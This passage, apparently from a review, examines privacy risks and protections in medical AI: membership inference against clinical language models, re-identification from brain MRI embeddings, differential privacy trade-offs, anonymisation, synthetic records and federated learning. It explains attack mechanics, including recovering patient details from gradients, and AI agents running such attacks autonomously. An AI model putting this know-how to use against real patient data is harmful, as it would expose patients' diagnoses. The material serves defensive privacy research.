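In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patients' records. Their attack compared the model's confidence on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with its confidence on 10,000 others. The attack's AUROC was 53.9%, and it did just as well when they reworded the questions and answers, so an attacker wouldn't need the exact text. The researchers describe the leakage as limited but measurable. But the score is an average, so a few patients could still be very exposed even though it is low.

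A later study found much more leakage. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on 378,035 notes from 192 US family practices, without removing the patients' names. They prompted it to write a note about a particular patient, varying how much information they gave it. The table shows the AUROC for two of the six diagnoses they tested, and how much the average AUROC across all six exceeded the average for similar patients outside the training data.

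| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Average gain from training on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job and number of children | 51% | 58% | 0 points |
| The same, plus the patient's name | 61% | 55% | 2.0 points |
| The same, plus some medications | 62% | 67% | 2.4 points |
| Name, birth date, last visit date, doctor and practice | 91% | 82% | 22.3 points |

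An appointment reminder could contain all the details in the last row. With those details, 96% of the generated notes copied some text word for word from the patient's own records, drawing on an average of nearly three separate visits. Harmless standard phrases, such as lists of normal findings, made up 36% of the copied text, so a simple count of copied words would overstate the damage.

The AUROC figures for diagnoses also overstate how reliable the attack would be in practice. Ronaghi and colleagues calculated them only from notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which was about a third of the notes for abortion and HIV. About half of the patients in each test had the diagnosis, while fewer than 1% of those in the training data had HIV, so a real attacker would get more false alarms for each true case. They also chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and tested the model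 without the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant.

The most important difference from the other studies is probably that the training notes contained names. A model trained on notes that link a name to a diagnosis can learn that link, and an attacker can then use the name to retrieve the diagnosis. De-identifying the notes before training should make this harder, but Ronaghi and colleagues did not test by how much.

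### Images the model has never seen

An imaging model can expose patients whose scans were never in its training data. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* tested five ready-made models that convert a brain scan into an embedding. None had been trained on the scans used in the test. The attacker has a hospital's embeddings and a separate set of scans, and looks for the closest match between them. With the most revealing models, the closest match came from the right person up to 99% of the time in a collection of 69 people, and more than 90% of the time in a collection of 150.

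These collections made the task easier than it would be in practice. A hospital archive has far more than 150 people who could be mistaken for one another, and everyone in the smaller collection had at least four scans, which gave the attacker several chances to find a match. As with chest radiographs, a match identifies someone only if the attacker's own scan has a name attached.

Researchers have disagreed about similar results for other images. The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* describes a comment in *npj Digital Medicine* that cites re-identification rates of up to 94% for retinal images and warns against confusing predicting someone's age or sex with identifying them. According to *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, researchers later questioned whether some of the matches reported for retinal images and chest radiographs came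 from anything specific to these models, or from image similarity and the way hospitals had taken the images.

### Does the attacker already have the record?

Tonekaboni's co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi raised the objection in MIT News that a well-informed attacker has little left to learn. This seems especially true of membership inference, because the attacker must already have a patient's record to test whether the model was trained on it. Knolle and colleagues' attack also requires the correct answer, since it measures the model's confidence in that answer. For a model that predicts lung cancer, the correct answer is itself the private information. An attacker could try both possible answers, but the researchers didn't test how well this would work.

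One reply is that membership can reveal something the record does not contain. Learning that someone's routine blood test was used to train an immunotherapy model reveals that they have cancer, which the test itself doesn't show. Georg Kaissis, one of the study's senior researchers, suggests in the Technical University of Munich's report that the attacker might have obtained the blood test in a cyberattack. But thieves who break into a hospital's computers will often find the diagnosis there too, which weakens this reply. It is stronger when the record comes from a source that doesn't hold the diagnosis, such as a laboratory or an employer's health check.

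Attackers may also need less than the full record. Knolle and colleagues repeated their attack on the emergency records using only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and on the heart tracings using only one of the usual twelve leads. The attack generally became less successful, but some patients remained highly exposed in both cases.

Ronaghi and colleagues, including Ghassemi, give the best reply. They found that the model disclosed diagnoses to an attacker who knew only when and where a patient had seen her doctor. A relative or a billing clerk could know this while having very little of her medical record. In principle, an attacker may need to know nothing about the patient. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks an image generator for an ordinary brain scan and receives a near-copy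 of a real patient's.

Ghassemi's objection is therefore persuasive for most diagnostic models trained on a mixed group of patients, but much less so for models trained on people with a single disease or language models trained on notes that still contain names.

### From research models to hospitals

None of these researchers attacked a model that a hospital was using. Knolle and colleagues came closest, by attacking two chest radiograph models that anyone can download. They used a third public model as their only reference and needed no specialised hardware. The attack's AUROC was 61% for one model and 65% for the other. But the patients in the training data came from one hospital and the comparison patients from another, so the attack may have succeeded partly by telling the two hospitals' images apart. Knolle and colleagues argue that a real attacker would face the same kind of difference.

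A hospital can make the attack harder by limiting who may use the model, or by showing a category such as "high risk" instead of an exact probability. But its model may be larger than most of those tested. The hospital can find out how exposed its patients are only by auditing the model itself.

AI agents could make such audits cheaper, but attackers could use the same agents. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave three commercial language models written instructions for a security audit of six small clinical models, with membership inference as one of four attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their audits correctly, and GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. All 54 attempts cost about $47 in total. The agents had to write their own code, but the instructions described each attack step by step. *Automated Membership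 Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) has agents invent the attacks, and reports that these perform as well as the best existing ones.

Cheaper audits will not help if they miss the patients most at risk. Eniolade's audit scored membership inference by its average accuracy on at most 200 patients from the training data and a similar number of others. The reference accuracy was below 52% for all six models, so they received nearly full marks for privacy. But if one patient in 1,000 were highly exposed, a random sample of 200 would include none of these patients about four times out of five.

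## Experiments on the accuracy lost to privacy protection

Researchers measure the accuracy lost to privacy protection by training the same model with and without it, then testing both versions on patients whose data was not used in training. Most of these experiments use DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on training and adds noise. The loss ranges from less than one point of AUROC to more than 25, depending on the data, the privacy budget and the model's pretraining.

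### Nearly 600,000 chest radiographs

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained models on five collections of chest radiographs from four countries, 591,884 images in all. Each model had to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia and partial lung collapse, and to identify radiographs with no finding. They trained the models without privacy protection and at four privacy budgets, with ε of at most 1, 3, 6 or 9.

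They also varied the network's starting point, which depends on the images it learned from before a developer adapted it (pretraining). The table shows average AUROC across the five collections for each starting point.

| What the network had learned from | No privacy | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 1 | Loss at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random start) | 63.9% | 52.9% | 52.1% | 11.8 points |
| Everyday photographs with labels | 84.6% | 72.6% | 66.8% | 17.8 points |
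| 1.7 billion web images without labels | 85.7% | 75.4% | 73.2% | 12.5 points |
| Chest radiographs with labels | 87.1% | 83.0% | 82.1% | 5.1 points |
| The same radiographs, using DP-SGD | 84.4% | 77.9% | 77.2% | 7.3 points |

Without privacy protection, the four pretrained networks scored within three points of one another. At ε ≤ 1, they were up to 15 points apart. Every step of DP-SGD is noisy, and the privacy budget limits how many steps the developer can take. A network pretrained only on everyday photographs has to learn to recognize diseased lungs from those few noisy steps, while one pretrained on radiographs needs only small adjustments. The difference was greatest in the smallest collection (12,000 training images), where the model pretrained on photographs lost 29 points and the one pretrained on radiographs lost 4.

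This advantage may be smaller for a new task. The radiograph network had already learned the same five labels, so it had little left to learn from private training. In seven of the 100 private runs, all of which started from the radiograph network, the model performed best after one pass through the data. A hospital that wants to detect a disease missing from the pretraining labels might lose more than five points.

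With the best starting point, tightening the privacy budget from 9 to 1 lowered accuracy by only about one point. For an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a radiograph was in the training data, it also lowers the formal limit on that certainty from 99.99% to 73%. A hospital that has already accepted the loss of accuracy from DP-SGD therefore has little reason to choose a weak guarantee. The noise may not explain all of the remaining four-point gap, because the researchers flipped and rotated images to add variety only when training without privacy.

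Training fewer parameters also helps, since DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. The researchers tried low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small addition to it. When the original network had been trained on radiographs, this cut the accuracy loss at ε ≤ 1 from 3.8 points to 1.8 in one collection and from 5.5 to 2.5 in another.

### The patients behind the starting point

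The best starting point came from pretraining on 153,255 radiographs of patients at a Boston hospital, but the privacy guarantee for the later training does not cover those patients. Using DP-SGD for the pretraining as well, to protect them too, reduced performance by about five more points. Protecting both groups of patients reduced performance by about ten points compared with the best model trained without privacy protection. Even then, the Boston patients got a guarantee of only ε = 7.93, which barely limits a well-informed attacker.

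Even so, this version scored 4 points higher at ε ≤ 1 than the one pretrained on web images, which used no patient data before the private training. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that developers publish networks pretrained in this way, with a stated privacy guarantee, for hospitals to adapt. This seems a sensible compromise if the hospital's patients resemble the earlier ones. When the researchers tested models on collections left out of training, those pretrained on radiographs scored highest on four of the five. The exception was a German collection taken mainly in intensive care, whereas the Boston radiographs came from an emergency department.

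### What two or five points mean for missed diagnoses

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 10,000 radiographs, 500 of which show a disease. It sets the threshold so that the model wrongly flags 20% of the other patients, or 1,900 people. If the model's scores for sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, the share of sick patients it finds is

Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 0.84)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Starting from the 87.1% in the table above, a fall of two or five points has these effects:

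| AUROC | Sick patients found | Sick patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| 87.1% | 388 | 112 |
| 85.1% | 368 | 132 |
| 82.1% | 338 | 162 |

A two-point fall means 20 more missed diagnoses, and a five-point fall means 50 more, an increase of nearly half.

A hospital could instead accept more false alarms to miss fewer patients. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues chose a new threshold for each model, after which most of the loss was in false alarms. For the model pretrained on radiographs, the share of sick patients found fell from 81.0% to 77.9% at ε ≤ 1, and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 78.1% to 72.1%. In the same hospital, that would mean about 15 more missed diagnoses and 570 more false alarms. For the model pretrained on photographs, it would mean about 60 more missed diagnoses and 1,560 more false alarms. These figures use averages over the five labels, so those for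 any one disease could be quite different.

Accuracy also depends on which collections a model has trained on. At ε ≤ 1, the model pretrained on radiographs scored 5.6 points lower on collections left out of its training than on those it had trained on. If more hospitals contributed records because of a privacy guarantee, the added variety might recover some of the accuracy lost to the noise, but none of these experiments tested this.

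### Losses for other kinds of data

Mohammadi and colleagues collected results from studies of many kinds of medical data. The table gives one example of each of five kinds.

| Data | Measure | No privacy | Strict budget | Looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | AUROC | 89.7% | 84.0% (ε = 0.5) | 87.4% (ε = 7.9) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUROC | 99.7% | 92.0% (ε = 0.5) | 99.3% (ε = 8) |
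| Skin images | Accuracy | 69.1% | 43% (ε = 3) | 61.2% (ε = 10) |
| Speech recordings | Accuracy | 99.1% | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) | 95.3% (ε = 7.5) |
| Tabular records | AUROC | 98% | 70% (ε = 1) | 92% (ε = 10) |

The rows show how much results vary, but they can't be used to rank data types. The studies differed in difficulty, size and measure of success, and the one on tabular records added noise in a different way from DP-SGD. Results also vary within a single data type. Among the chest radiograph studies in the review, one AUROC fell from 99% to 96.5% at ε = 2 and another from 96% to 84% at ε = 0.5. Some differences are probably due to chance. In a study of tissue slides, accuracy was 81% at ε = 2.9 but 78% at ε = 10, even though the weaker protection at ε = 10 should not make a model worse.

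Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh led the studies behind the radiograph, CT and speech results, also led the 2026 radiograph study, and is the review's corresponding author. These results may well be right, but other groups have confirmed them less than a reader might assume from the number of papers.

The claim that noise leaves accuracy intact, which readers may come across in news about medical AI, is wrong as a general statement. At strict privacy budgets, all five examples in the table lost at least five points, and so did every starting point in the 2026 radiograph study. The CT result at ε = 8 comes close to supporting the claim, as does another study in the review, in which models tested on patients from other institutions had an AUROC of 67–89% with privacy and 68–90% without. The reviewers suggest that noise can sometimes stop a model from fitting its own hospital too closely.

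Some performance measures can hide the loss caused by privacy protection. *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a model trained on 100,000 diagnosis records from a South Korean hospital. With DP-SGD at ε ≈ 2.5, the model's accuracy was 95%, and the paper calls its performance clinically acceptable. But its AUROC was 72.9%, compared with 97.5% without privacy protection. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, so if 5% of patients have a disease, a model that classifies every patient as healthy is 95% accurate but detects no cases.

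It is also unclear how much patients gained in return for this 25-point loss. Membership inference did no better than guessing even before the researchers added noise. The noise did stop an attacker from closely copying the model by sending it many queries, but this mainly protects the hospital's investment. Patients gained a formal guarantee against better attacks, but the experiment could not measure how much that guarantee is worth to them.

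### The case for a very large ε

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues argued in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024) that hospitals could avoid most of the accuracy loss by choosing an ε so large that it guarantees almost no privacy. They trained models without pretraining on a large collection of radiology images, 10,015 skin images and a small set of liver scans.

At ε = 1, the models trained on the two small datasets lost most of their accuracy. The skin model had to identify patients who needed immediate treatment, and its score fell from 52 to 16 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The liver model had to outline tumours, and the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones fell from 28% to 1%. The model trained on the large collection kept 90% of its score.

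The researchers then tried to reconstruct the training images. They assumed the attacker ran the server coordinating training across several hospitals and could choose the network's design and settings. Without noise, this attacker recovered nearly every image. At ε = 10⁹, the attacker recovered no image well enough to count as a success, and the skin and liver models did about as well as they did without privacy protection. Ziller and colleagues concluded that it was negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy.

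Their evidence supports adding a little noise rather than none. But the formal guarantee at ε = 10⁹ does not rule out an attacker reconstructing every image, so the protection depends on nobody inventing a better attack. The researchers acknowledged this and warned against treating their results as permission to use any privacy budget.

They also thought membership inference had very little practical relevance, although one of them, Georg Kaissis, later helped lead Knolle and colleagues' study of it. A hospital worried about membership inference cannot rely on the 2024 result, which concerned only reconstruction.

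### Who loses accuracy

Noise added for privacy can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, but researchers have seldom measured this effect in medical models. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that compared groups under differential privacy. All five looked at age and sex, and one, on chest CT scans, also looked at race.

In a study of speech recordings, private training reduced accuracy more for some age groups than for others, whereas an earlier study of chest radiographs found that it mostly did not widen the gaps between ages or sexes. The 2026 radiograph study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues helps to explain the disagreement, because it shows that changing only the model's starting point can change whether private training widens or narrows the gap. The study divided patients into three age bands and measured the gap in AUROC between the best and worst.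 At ε ≤ 1, the gap grew from 3.9 to 4.4 points in models first trained on radiographs and from 5.0 to 6.2 in those first trained on web images, but shrank from 6.6 to 6.2 in those first trained on everyday photographs.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer. When training started from the photographs, the AUROC for the worst-served group fell by 17.7 points, and the gap shrank only because other patients' results got worse too. The model with a random start had the smallest gap at ε ≤ 1 because it was close to guessing for everybody. The performance of the worst-served group is more informative. It was 78.2% with the radiographs and 61.3% with the photographs, so a better starting point helped this group more than it helped the average patient. The worst-served group was usually patients aged 70 or over.

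Knolle and colleagues found that membership inference exposed some under-represented patients, including Black patients and those on Medicaid, more than others. If the same groups also lose the most accuracy when noise is added to protect privacy, a hospital must choose between leaving them exposed and giving them a less accurate model.

Nobody has yet shown that the groups most exposed are also the ones that lose the most accuracy. Knolle and colleagues measured exposure by characteristics including race and type of insurance, while the studies of accuracy mostly compared ages and sexes. The lists Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used do not record race or ethnicity. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure each group's exposure and loss of accuracy in the same dataset.

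Privacy loss and lower accuracy also harm different people at different times. Patients in the training data face a privacy risk, but are harmed by it only if someone attacks the model. A less accurate model affects later patients every time a doctor uses it. The Black patients whose records were used for training may not be the ones who benefit from the model, so it is hard to justify choosing accuracy or privacy by saying that the group's gains outweigh its losses. The best solutions avoid this choice by using a better starting point, collecting more records from small groups or restricting who can query the model.

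### Predicting sepsis from anonymised tables

A hospital can also protect patients by altering their records before anyone trains a model on them. *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing* (Wei, Benson and Capan, 2025) tested this on the records of 119,871 adults treated at two US hospitals between 2013 and 2015. The records already complied with HIPAA. The researchers treated six details as quasi-identifiers: age, gender, race, ethnicity, length of stay and number of visits.

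On these six details, 41,445 patients (35%) matched fewer than nine others. They included nearly everyone with more than two visits, nearly all Hispanic patients and almost half of Black patients. To hide them, the researchers grouped similar patients, then replaced each number with the group's average and each category with the group's most common value. They compared three methods of forming the groups, including one of their own.

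The researchers then trained six kinds of model to identify patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Anonymisation made little difference to most of the models. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, found 62.0% of sepsis patients before anonymisation and 61.7% after anonymisation with the researchers' own method. In both cases, about 71% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The largest loss was in another type of model, which found 57.3% instead of 61.0%.

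This is encouraging, but the researchers altered only six of the 106 columns. The rest included patients' past illnesses and the diagnoses recorded at the end of their stay. These probably accounted for most of the predictive accuracy, and an attacker could still use them as quasi-identifiers. A doctor trying to detect sepsis early would also not yet have the end-of-stay diagnoses.

In the South Korean study, researchers deleted every record whose quasi-identifiers matched those of fewer than four others. When they also counted the quarter of admission and whether a diagnosis was the main one as quasi-identifiers, they had to delete 56–66% of the records. A hospital can therefore report a small loss of accuracy partly because it assumed that attackers know very little, and so counted fewer columns as quasi-identifiers.

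Wei and colleagues conclude that basic k-anonymity gives limited protection and that their own method works better. The comparison is not entirely fair. With groups of at least five patients, k-anonymity reduced the number at risk by only 14%, but the researchers counted anyone in a group smaller than ten as at risk. With groups of at least ten, k-anonymity left nobody at risk by that measure, although about 260 patients were still in groups where everyone shared a sensitive detail.

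They also tried removing the exposed patients altogether, which harmed the models much more than anonymising those patients did. The share of sepsis patients found by the logistic regression fell from 62% to 43%, and the share found by a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from 60% to 35%. One of the six models found more patients than before, but far more of its warnings were false. The exposed patients had stayed longer and visited more often, and more of them had sepsis, so removing them took away many of the most useful examples. Part of the fall may be due to differences between the test groups, because the researchers appear to have tested each model on patients from its own dataset. The result is still a good reason not to protect unusual patients by deleting their records.

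Wei (2026), in *Trade-offs between privacy and utility in machine learning*, extends the method by adjusting the anonymisation according to a model's performance, and reports that this improves both privacy and accuracy. A hospital would need to know in advance what the developer wants to predict, because a table adjusted for sepsis might be less useful for another disease.

### Synthetic records

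Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. No record belongs to a real person, so a hospital might hope to share them freely. But researchers might not reach the same conclusions from them as from the real data, and the synthetic records might still reveal something about the patients whose records the program imitated.

Kapar, Günther and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Reproduce Real-World Findings in Epidemiology?*, used synthetic records to repeat the analyses of six published studies. The studies covered blood pressure, body measurements, heart attacks, children's physical activity, loneliness and type 1 diabetes, and had between 262 and 113,527 participants. The program that generated the records uses decision trees to divide real people into small groups in which the details look unrelated. To make each synthetic record, it picks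 a group and draws each detail separately from the values in that group. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the program.

The synthetic data generally supported the original conclusions. In the heart attack study, 82% of patients and 24% of healthy participants were current smokers, compared with 80% and 25% in the synthetic records. The synthetic data reproduced rare characteristics less accurately. Only six healthy participants had high blood pressure, but a typical synthetic dataset had 13. An error of seven people hardly affects an average over 1,191 participants, but it more than doubles the size of this small group.

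Results were also worse for tables with many columns. The loneliness study had 47, and its synthetic results often did not match the original ones. On average, the confidence intervals from the real and synthetic data overlapped by only 29%. When the researchers first reduced the table to the nine variables in the final analysis, the overlap rose to 60%. In the diabetes study, which had 371 cases among 101,570 people, the same kind of preparation raised the overlap from 44% to 90% for an analysis of the cases alone. Someone therefore has to prepare the table for a particular question, which is difficult if a hospital wants to release one synthetic file for many purposes.

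The program can form groups as small as two people, and a synthetic person drawn from such a group may look a lot like one of them. Smaller groups generally gave more realistic data and more accurate results but increased the privacy risk, especially in the loneliness study. Kapar and colleagues recommend groups of at least five or ten when privacy matters. Their program does not mathematically guarantee privacy, and they leave a differentially private version for future work.

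Adding such a guarantee can substantially reduce accuracy. In a study of synthetic hospital records that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, AUROC fell from 80.0% without differential privacy to 66.1% at ε = 1, and was still only 67.8% at ε = 10. Kapar and colleagues' better results therefore don't show that synthetic records can be both accurate and provably private.

Researchers could tell that the loneliness results were wrong only because they had the real results to compare them with. Someone who found a new pattern in synthetic records would need to check it on real patients before relying on it. Synthetic data is therefore better suited to planning a study or testing software than to training a diagnostic model that nobody will check against real records.

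### What benchmark data leave out

Most of the experiments on radiographs measure how well a model reproduces a reading of the image. In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' collections, software extracted many of the labels from radiologists' reports. For others, experts marked the images or radiologists filled in structured forms. None of the labels recorded what happened to the patient later, so a private model that found nothing in Margaret Doyle's March radiograph would be scored as correct.

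The loss of accuracy might be larger for a model that predicts outcomes, because noise most easily hides faint patterns in small groups. Signs of a cancer that no doctor has yet noticed are probably fainter than those of fluid around the lungs, and fewer patients have them. This is an inference, and someone would have to retrain an outcome model with DP-SGD to test it.

Benchmark scores also don't measure how a hospital uses the model, which could make the same five-point loss almost harmless or dangerous. If a radiologist reads every image, they may catch some of the 50 extra patients whom the model misses in the worked example. If the hospital uses the model to decide which images a radiologist reads first, those patients could wait longer. If it sends home everyone whom the model clears, the missed diagnoses may go unnoticed until the patients come back. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues say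 that a private model would need testing on new patients in clinical use before a hospital deployed it.

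## Systems in use: pooled records, federated training and secure research environments

Hospitals can contribute Margaret Doyle's record to a shared model in three main ways. They can copy it into a pooled database, keep it on their own computers and send out only the changes it makes to the model (federated learning), or let researchers analyse it inside a secure research environment, from which only checked results may leave. Hospitals use all three, so there is evidence of what each arrangement gains and what it leaves exposed.

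### Cosmos: 300 million patients in one database

Epic, a US company that makes software for patient records, runs a pooled database called Cosmos. Epic's customers supply the records and elect the council that governs the database. In August 2025 Cosmos held de-identified records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems, mostly in the US. The records covered 16.3 billion visits and other contacts, or about 54 per patient. Cosmos links a patient's records from different hospitals, so if Doyle had her radiograph at one and her biopsy at another, both would appear in a single history.

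*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models developed using Cosmos to predict the next event in a patient's record, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a test result. To estimate Doyle's risk of a stroke, Comet would generate dozens of possible futures for her and count how many included a stroke. The researchers trained Comet on 90% of the 118 million adults they selected and tested it on patients from the rest.

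They compared Comet with models built for a single task. The largest Comet model predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge with an AUROC of 77.0%, against 71.7% for the best single-task model. If both models wrongly flagged 20% of the patients who did not return, and their scores followed bell curves as in the earlier example of missed diagnoses, Comet would find about 58% of the readmissions and the other model 49%. Comet also did better at predicting most complications of diabetes, but worse on every outcome tested in patients with high cholesterol.

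This is the best direct evidence of the benefits of wider access, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding patients. The single-task models also learned from Cosmos, using up to 5 million patient histories each, so the 5.3-point gap doesn't measure the advantage of Cosmos over one hospital's records. Larger Comet models did better than smaller ones on nearly every task, but the largest had 16 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained for much longer. It trained on 1.7 trillion tokens (short codes that stand for medical events), while the training records contained only about 136 billion, so it must have gone through the same patients about twelve times. To measure the value of wider access, someone would have to train the same model on 1 million, 10 million and 100 million patients and compare the results.

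Waxler and colleagues' experiments with smaller models give a rough idea of why a developer would want records from so many patients. The best number of parameters for a given amount of computing power, C, grew in proportion to C^0.520, and the best amount of training data in proportion to C^0.512. A developer with ten times the computing power should therefore use a model about 3.3 times as large and train it on about 3.3 times as many tokens. The best ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter. The average patient supplied about 1,280 tokens, so a hospital with a million similar patients could train a model of about 1.3 million parameters before it had to reuse any records. Cosmos has enough records for a model of about 136 million parameters. This ratio makes the most efficient use of computing power, but smaller collections can still produce useful models.

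The linked histories that make Cosmos valuable also make its patients easier to recognise. A set of diagnosis codes is often unique to one patient within a hospital, and a history that combines several hospitals contains more codes and dates. Only health systems that contribute records can use the data, which keeps out casual attackers but still leaves potential users in 310 organisations. Pooling also concentrates the risk, because one break-in could expose patients from all of these organisations.

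### MIMIC: a database that researchers can download

MIMIC is much smaller than Cosmos and much easier to access. Its records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and include detailed data from intensive care. Researchers must complete a course on research with human data, prove who they are and sign an agreement not to identify patients or share the files. They can then download the records to their own computers.

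After that, the hospital relies on thousands of people to keep their promises. It cannot see who opens a copy or get copies back. In 2023 PhysioNet, the website that distributes MIMIC, reminded users that sending the records to an online language model could break the agreement, because that means sharing them with another company.

Outside researchers can use MIMIC to check one another's work. Tonekaboni and colleagues and Stibbe and colleagues both used it to test whether medical models memorise patients' data. A researcher outside the contributing health systems could not run the same tests on Comet with Cosmos records. Restricting access to protect patients' privacy from attack also makes it harder to find out how well the system protects them.

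### One round of federated learning

In federated learning, a coordinator manages the training and the hospitals keep their records. They first have to agree on a common format, so that a potassium test, for example, has the same code everywhere. A typical round then works like this:

1. The coordinator sends every hospital a copy of the current model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients for a fixed time. Doyle's record changes her hospital's copy slightly.
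3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters, or the difference between the new and old ones. This is its update.
4. The coordinator averages the parameters and gives hospitals with more records more weight. In symbols, θ = Σ(nₖ/n)θₖ, where θₖ is hospital k's version, nₖ is its number of records and n is the total. Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, and one parameter has reached 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 in their copies. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44.
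5. The coordinator sends out the averaged model, and the next round begins.

Two early studies showed that hospitals could use federated training on a large scale. In 2021, Dayan and colleagues reported on EXAM, a model that used chest radiographs, vital signs and blood tests to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. Twenty institutions trained it on about 16,000 cases. Its average AUROC was above 0.92, which was 16% higher on average than that of models each institution trained alone. In 2022, Pati and colleagues trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. It was 33% better than an earlier model at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons try to remove.

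Neither result shows how federated learning compares with pooling the same records. Pati and colleagues' earlier model was trained on 231 patients from a public collection, so most of the improvement probably came from training on 27 times as many patients. The hospitals used federated learning because they could not easily pool their data.

### Federated, pooled and local training compared

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, made the missing comparison using 122,251 intensive care stays, one per patient, from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and MIMIC. Their models used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict 12 later events, including death and the need for a ventilator. The table shows the average AUROC at each hospital for each of four training methods.

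| Training records | Chicago | Northwestern | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the other two hospitals (average) | 76.0% | 77.6% | 76.9% |
| The hospital's own | 77.0% | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| All three, federated | 77.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| All three, pooled | 79.0% | 80.2% | 80.8% |

Federated training scored within two points of pooling, but it was no better than each hospital training on its own patients. The differences between the two were smaller than the margins of error, which were roughly 1 to 1.5 points on each score. Pooling scored an average of 1.3 points higher than local training. With longer training, this gain fell to 0.6 points, enough to find about one more of every hundred patients who went on to have the event, at the same rate of false alarms.

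These hospitals had plenty of their own data. When Burkhart and colleagues trained a hospital's local model on fewer patients, a federated model from the other two hospitals usually did better until the local one had about 3,000 training examples. This may explain why EXAM's gains were larger, since many of its 20 institutions had few cases. Sharing is therefore most valuable to small or new hospitals. It may also be most valuable for rare diseases, where no hospital has 3,000 patients, but Burkhart and colleagues did not test these separately.

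The type of model also affected how much the hospitals needed to share. LightGBM, a conventional method based on decision trees, lost 7.9 points of AUROC when the researchers moved it to another hospital, while the longer-trained event model lost 2.5. A hospital with no data could therefore use a reasonably good model from one other hospital without pooled records or federated training, although that model could still leak information about the patients in its training data.

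The researchers had gathered all the records in one place to make the comparison. They only simulated a federation, so their results don't show how secure a real one would be. At Chicago and Northwestern, they trained the models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones, which matches how a model would be used in practice. They couldn't do this with MIMIC, which protects privacy by shifting each patient's dates by a random amount. This hides the order in which patients were treated, so the researchers had to divide them into training and test groups at random.

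### How an update gives a patient away

An update can reveal patient records even though it doesn't contain them, because it is calculated from them. The simplest case is a model with one layer that multiplies each of a patient's details, xⱼ, by a weight, wⱼ, and adds the products to a constant, b. If the hospital trains on one patient, the gradient is δxⱼ for each weight and δ for the constant, where δ depends on how wrong the prediction was. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the first by the second to recover xⱼ exactly. If the gradient is 6.2 for the age weight and 0.1 for the constant, the patient is 62.

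Real updates combine many patients and many steps, so dividing gives only a blurred average. An attacker can instead start with a random image, calculate the update it would produce, and adjust the image until its update matches the real one. Large batches and long training between rounds make this harder. A dishonest coordinator can make it easier by designing the network to expose images. Ziller and colleagues recovered nearly every training image this way. Rahimian and colleagues conclude that updates leak unless hospitals add a formal privacy guarantee.

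Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the coordinator. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add up the numbers 5, 3 and 4. Every pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its own number and the other subtracts. A and B choose 70, A and C choose 20, and B and C choose 50. A sends 5 + 70 + 20 = 95, B sends 3 − 70 + 50 = −17, and C sends 4 − 20 − 50 = −66. Each result is meaningless alone, but when the three are added, the random numbers cancel and the total is 12. The hospitals do this for every parameter.

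If A and B conspire, they can subtract their own numbers from the total and learn C's, so the method offers little protection in a small group that includes dishonest members. Secure aggregation also makes it harder for the coordinator to notice that a hospital has sent a faulty or malicious update. It doesn't change the finished model, so anyone who can query the model can still try membership inference.

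Adding noise also protects the finished model, as it does in DP-SGD, with a similar loss of accuracy. Combining noise with secure aggregation reduces that loss. If 20 hospitals each add enough noise to protect their own updates, the total contains √20, or about 4.5, times as much noise as one hospital added. If secure aggregation hides the separate updates, only the total needs protection, and each hospital can divide its noise by about 4.5. This works only if enough hospitals add their share.

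Fewer rounds would also give an attacker fewer updates to study. Burkhart and colleagues got nearly all the benefit of federated learning within five to ten rounds, and the AUROC after a single round was only 1.4 points lower than after ten. A cautious group of hospitals could accept that loss. But hospitals usually take part in more than one project, and according to Rahimian and colleagues they often combine privacy tools without a shared record of the total privacy loss.

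### Computing on encrypted records

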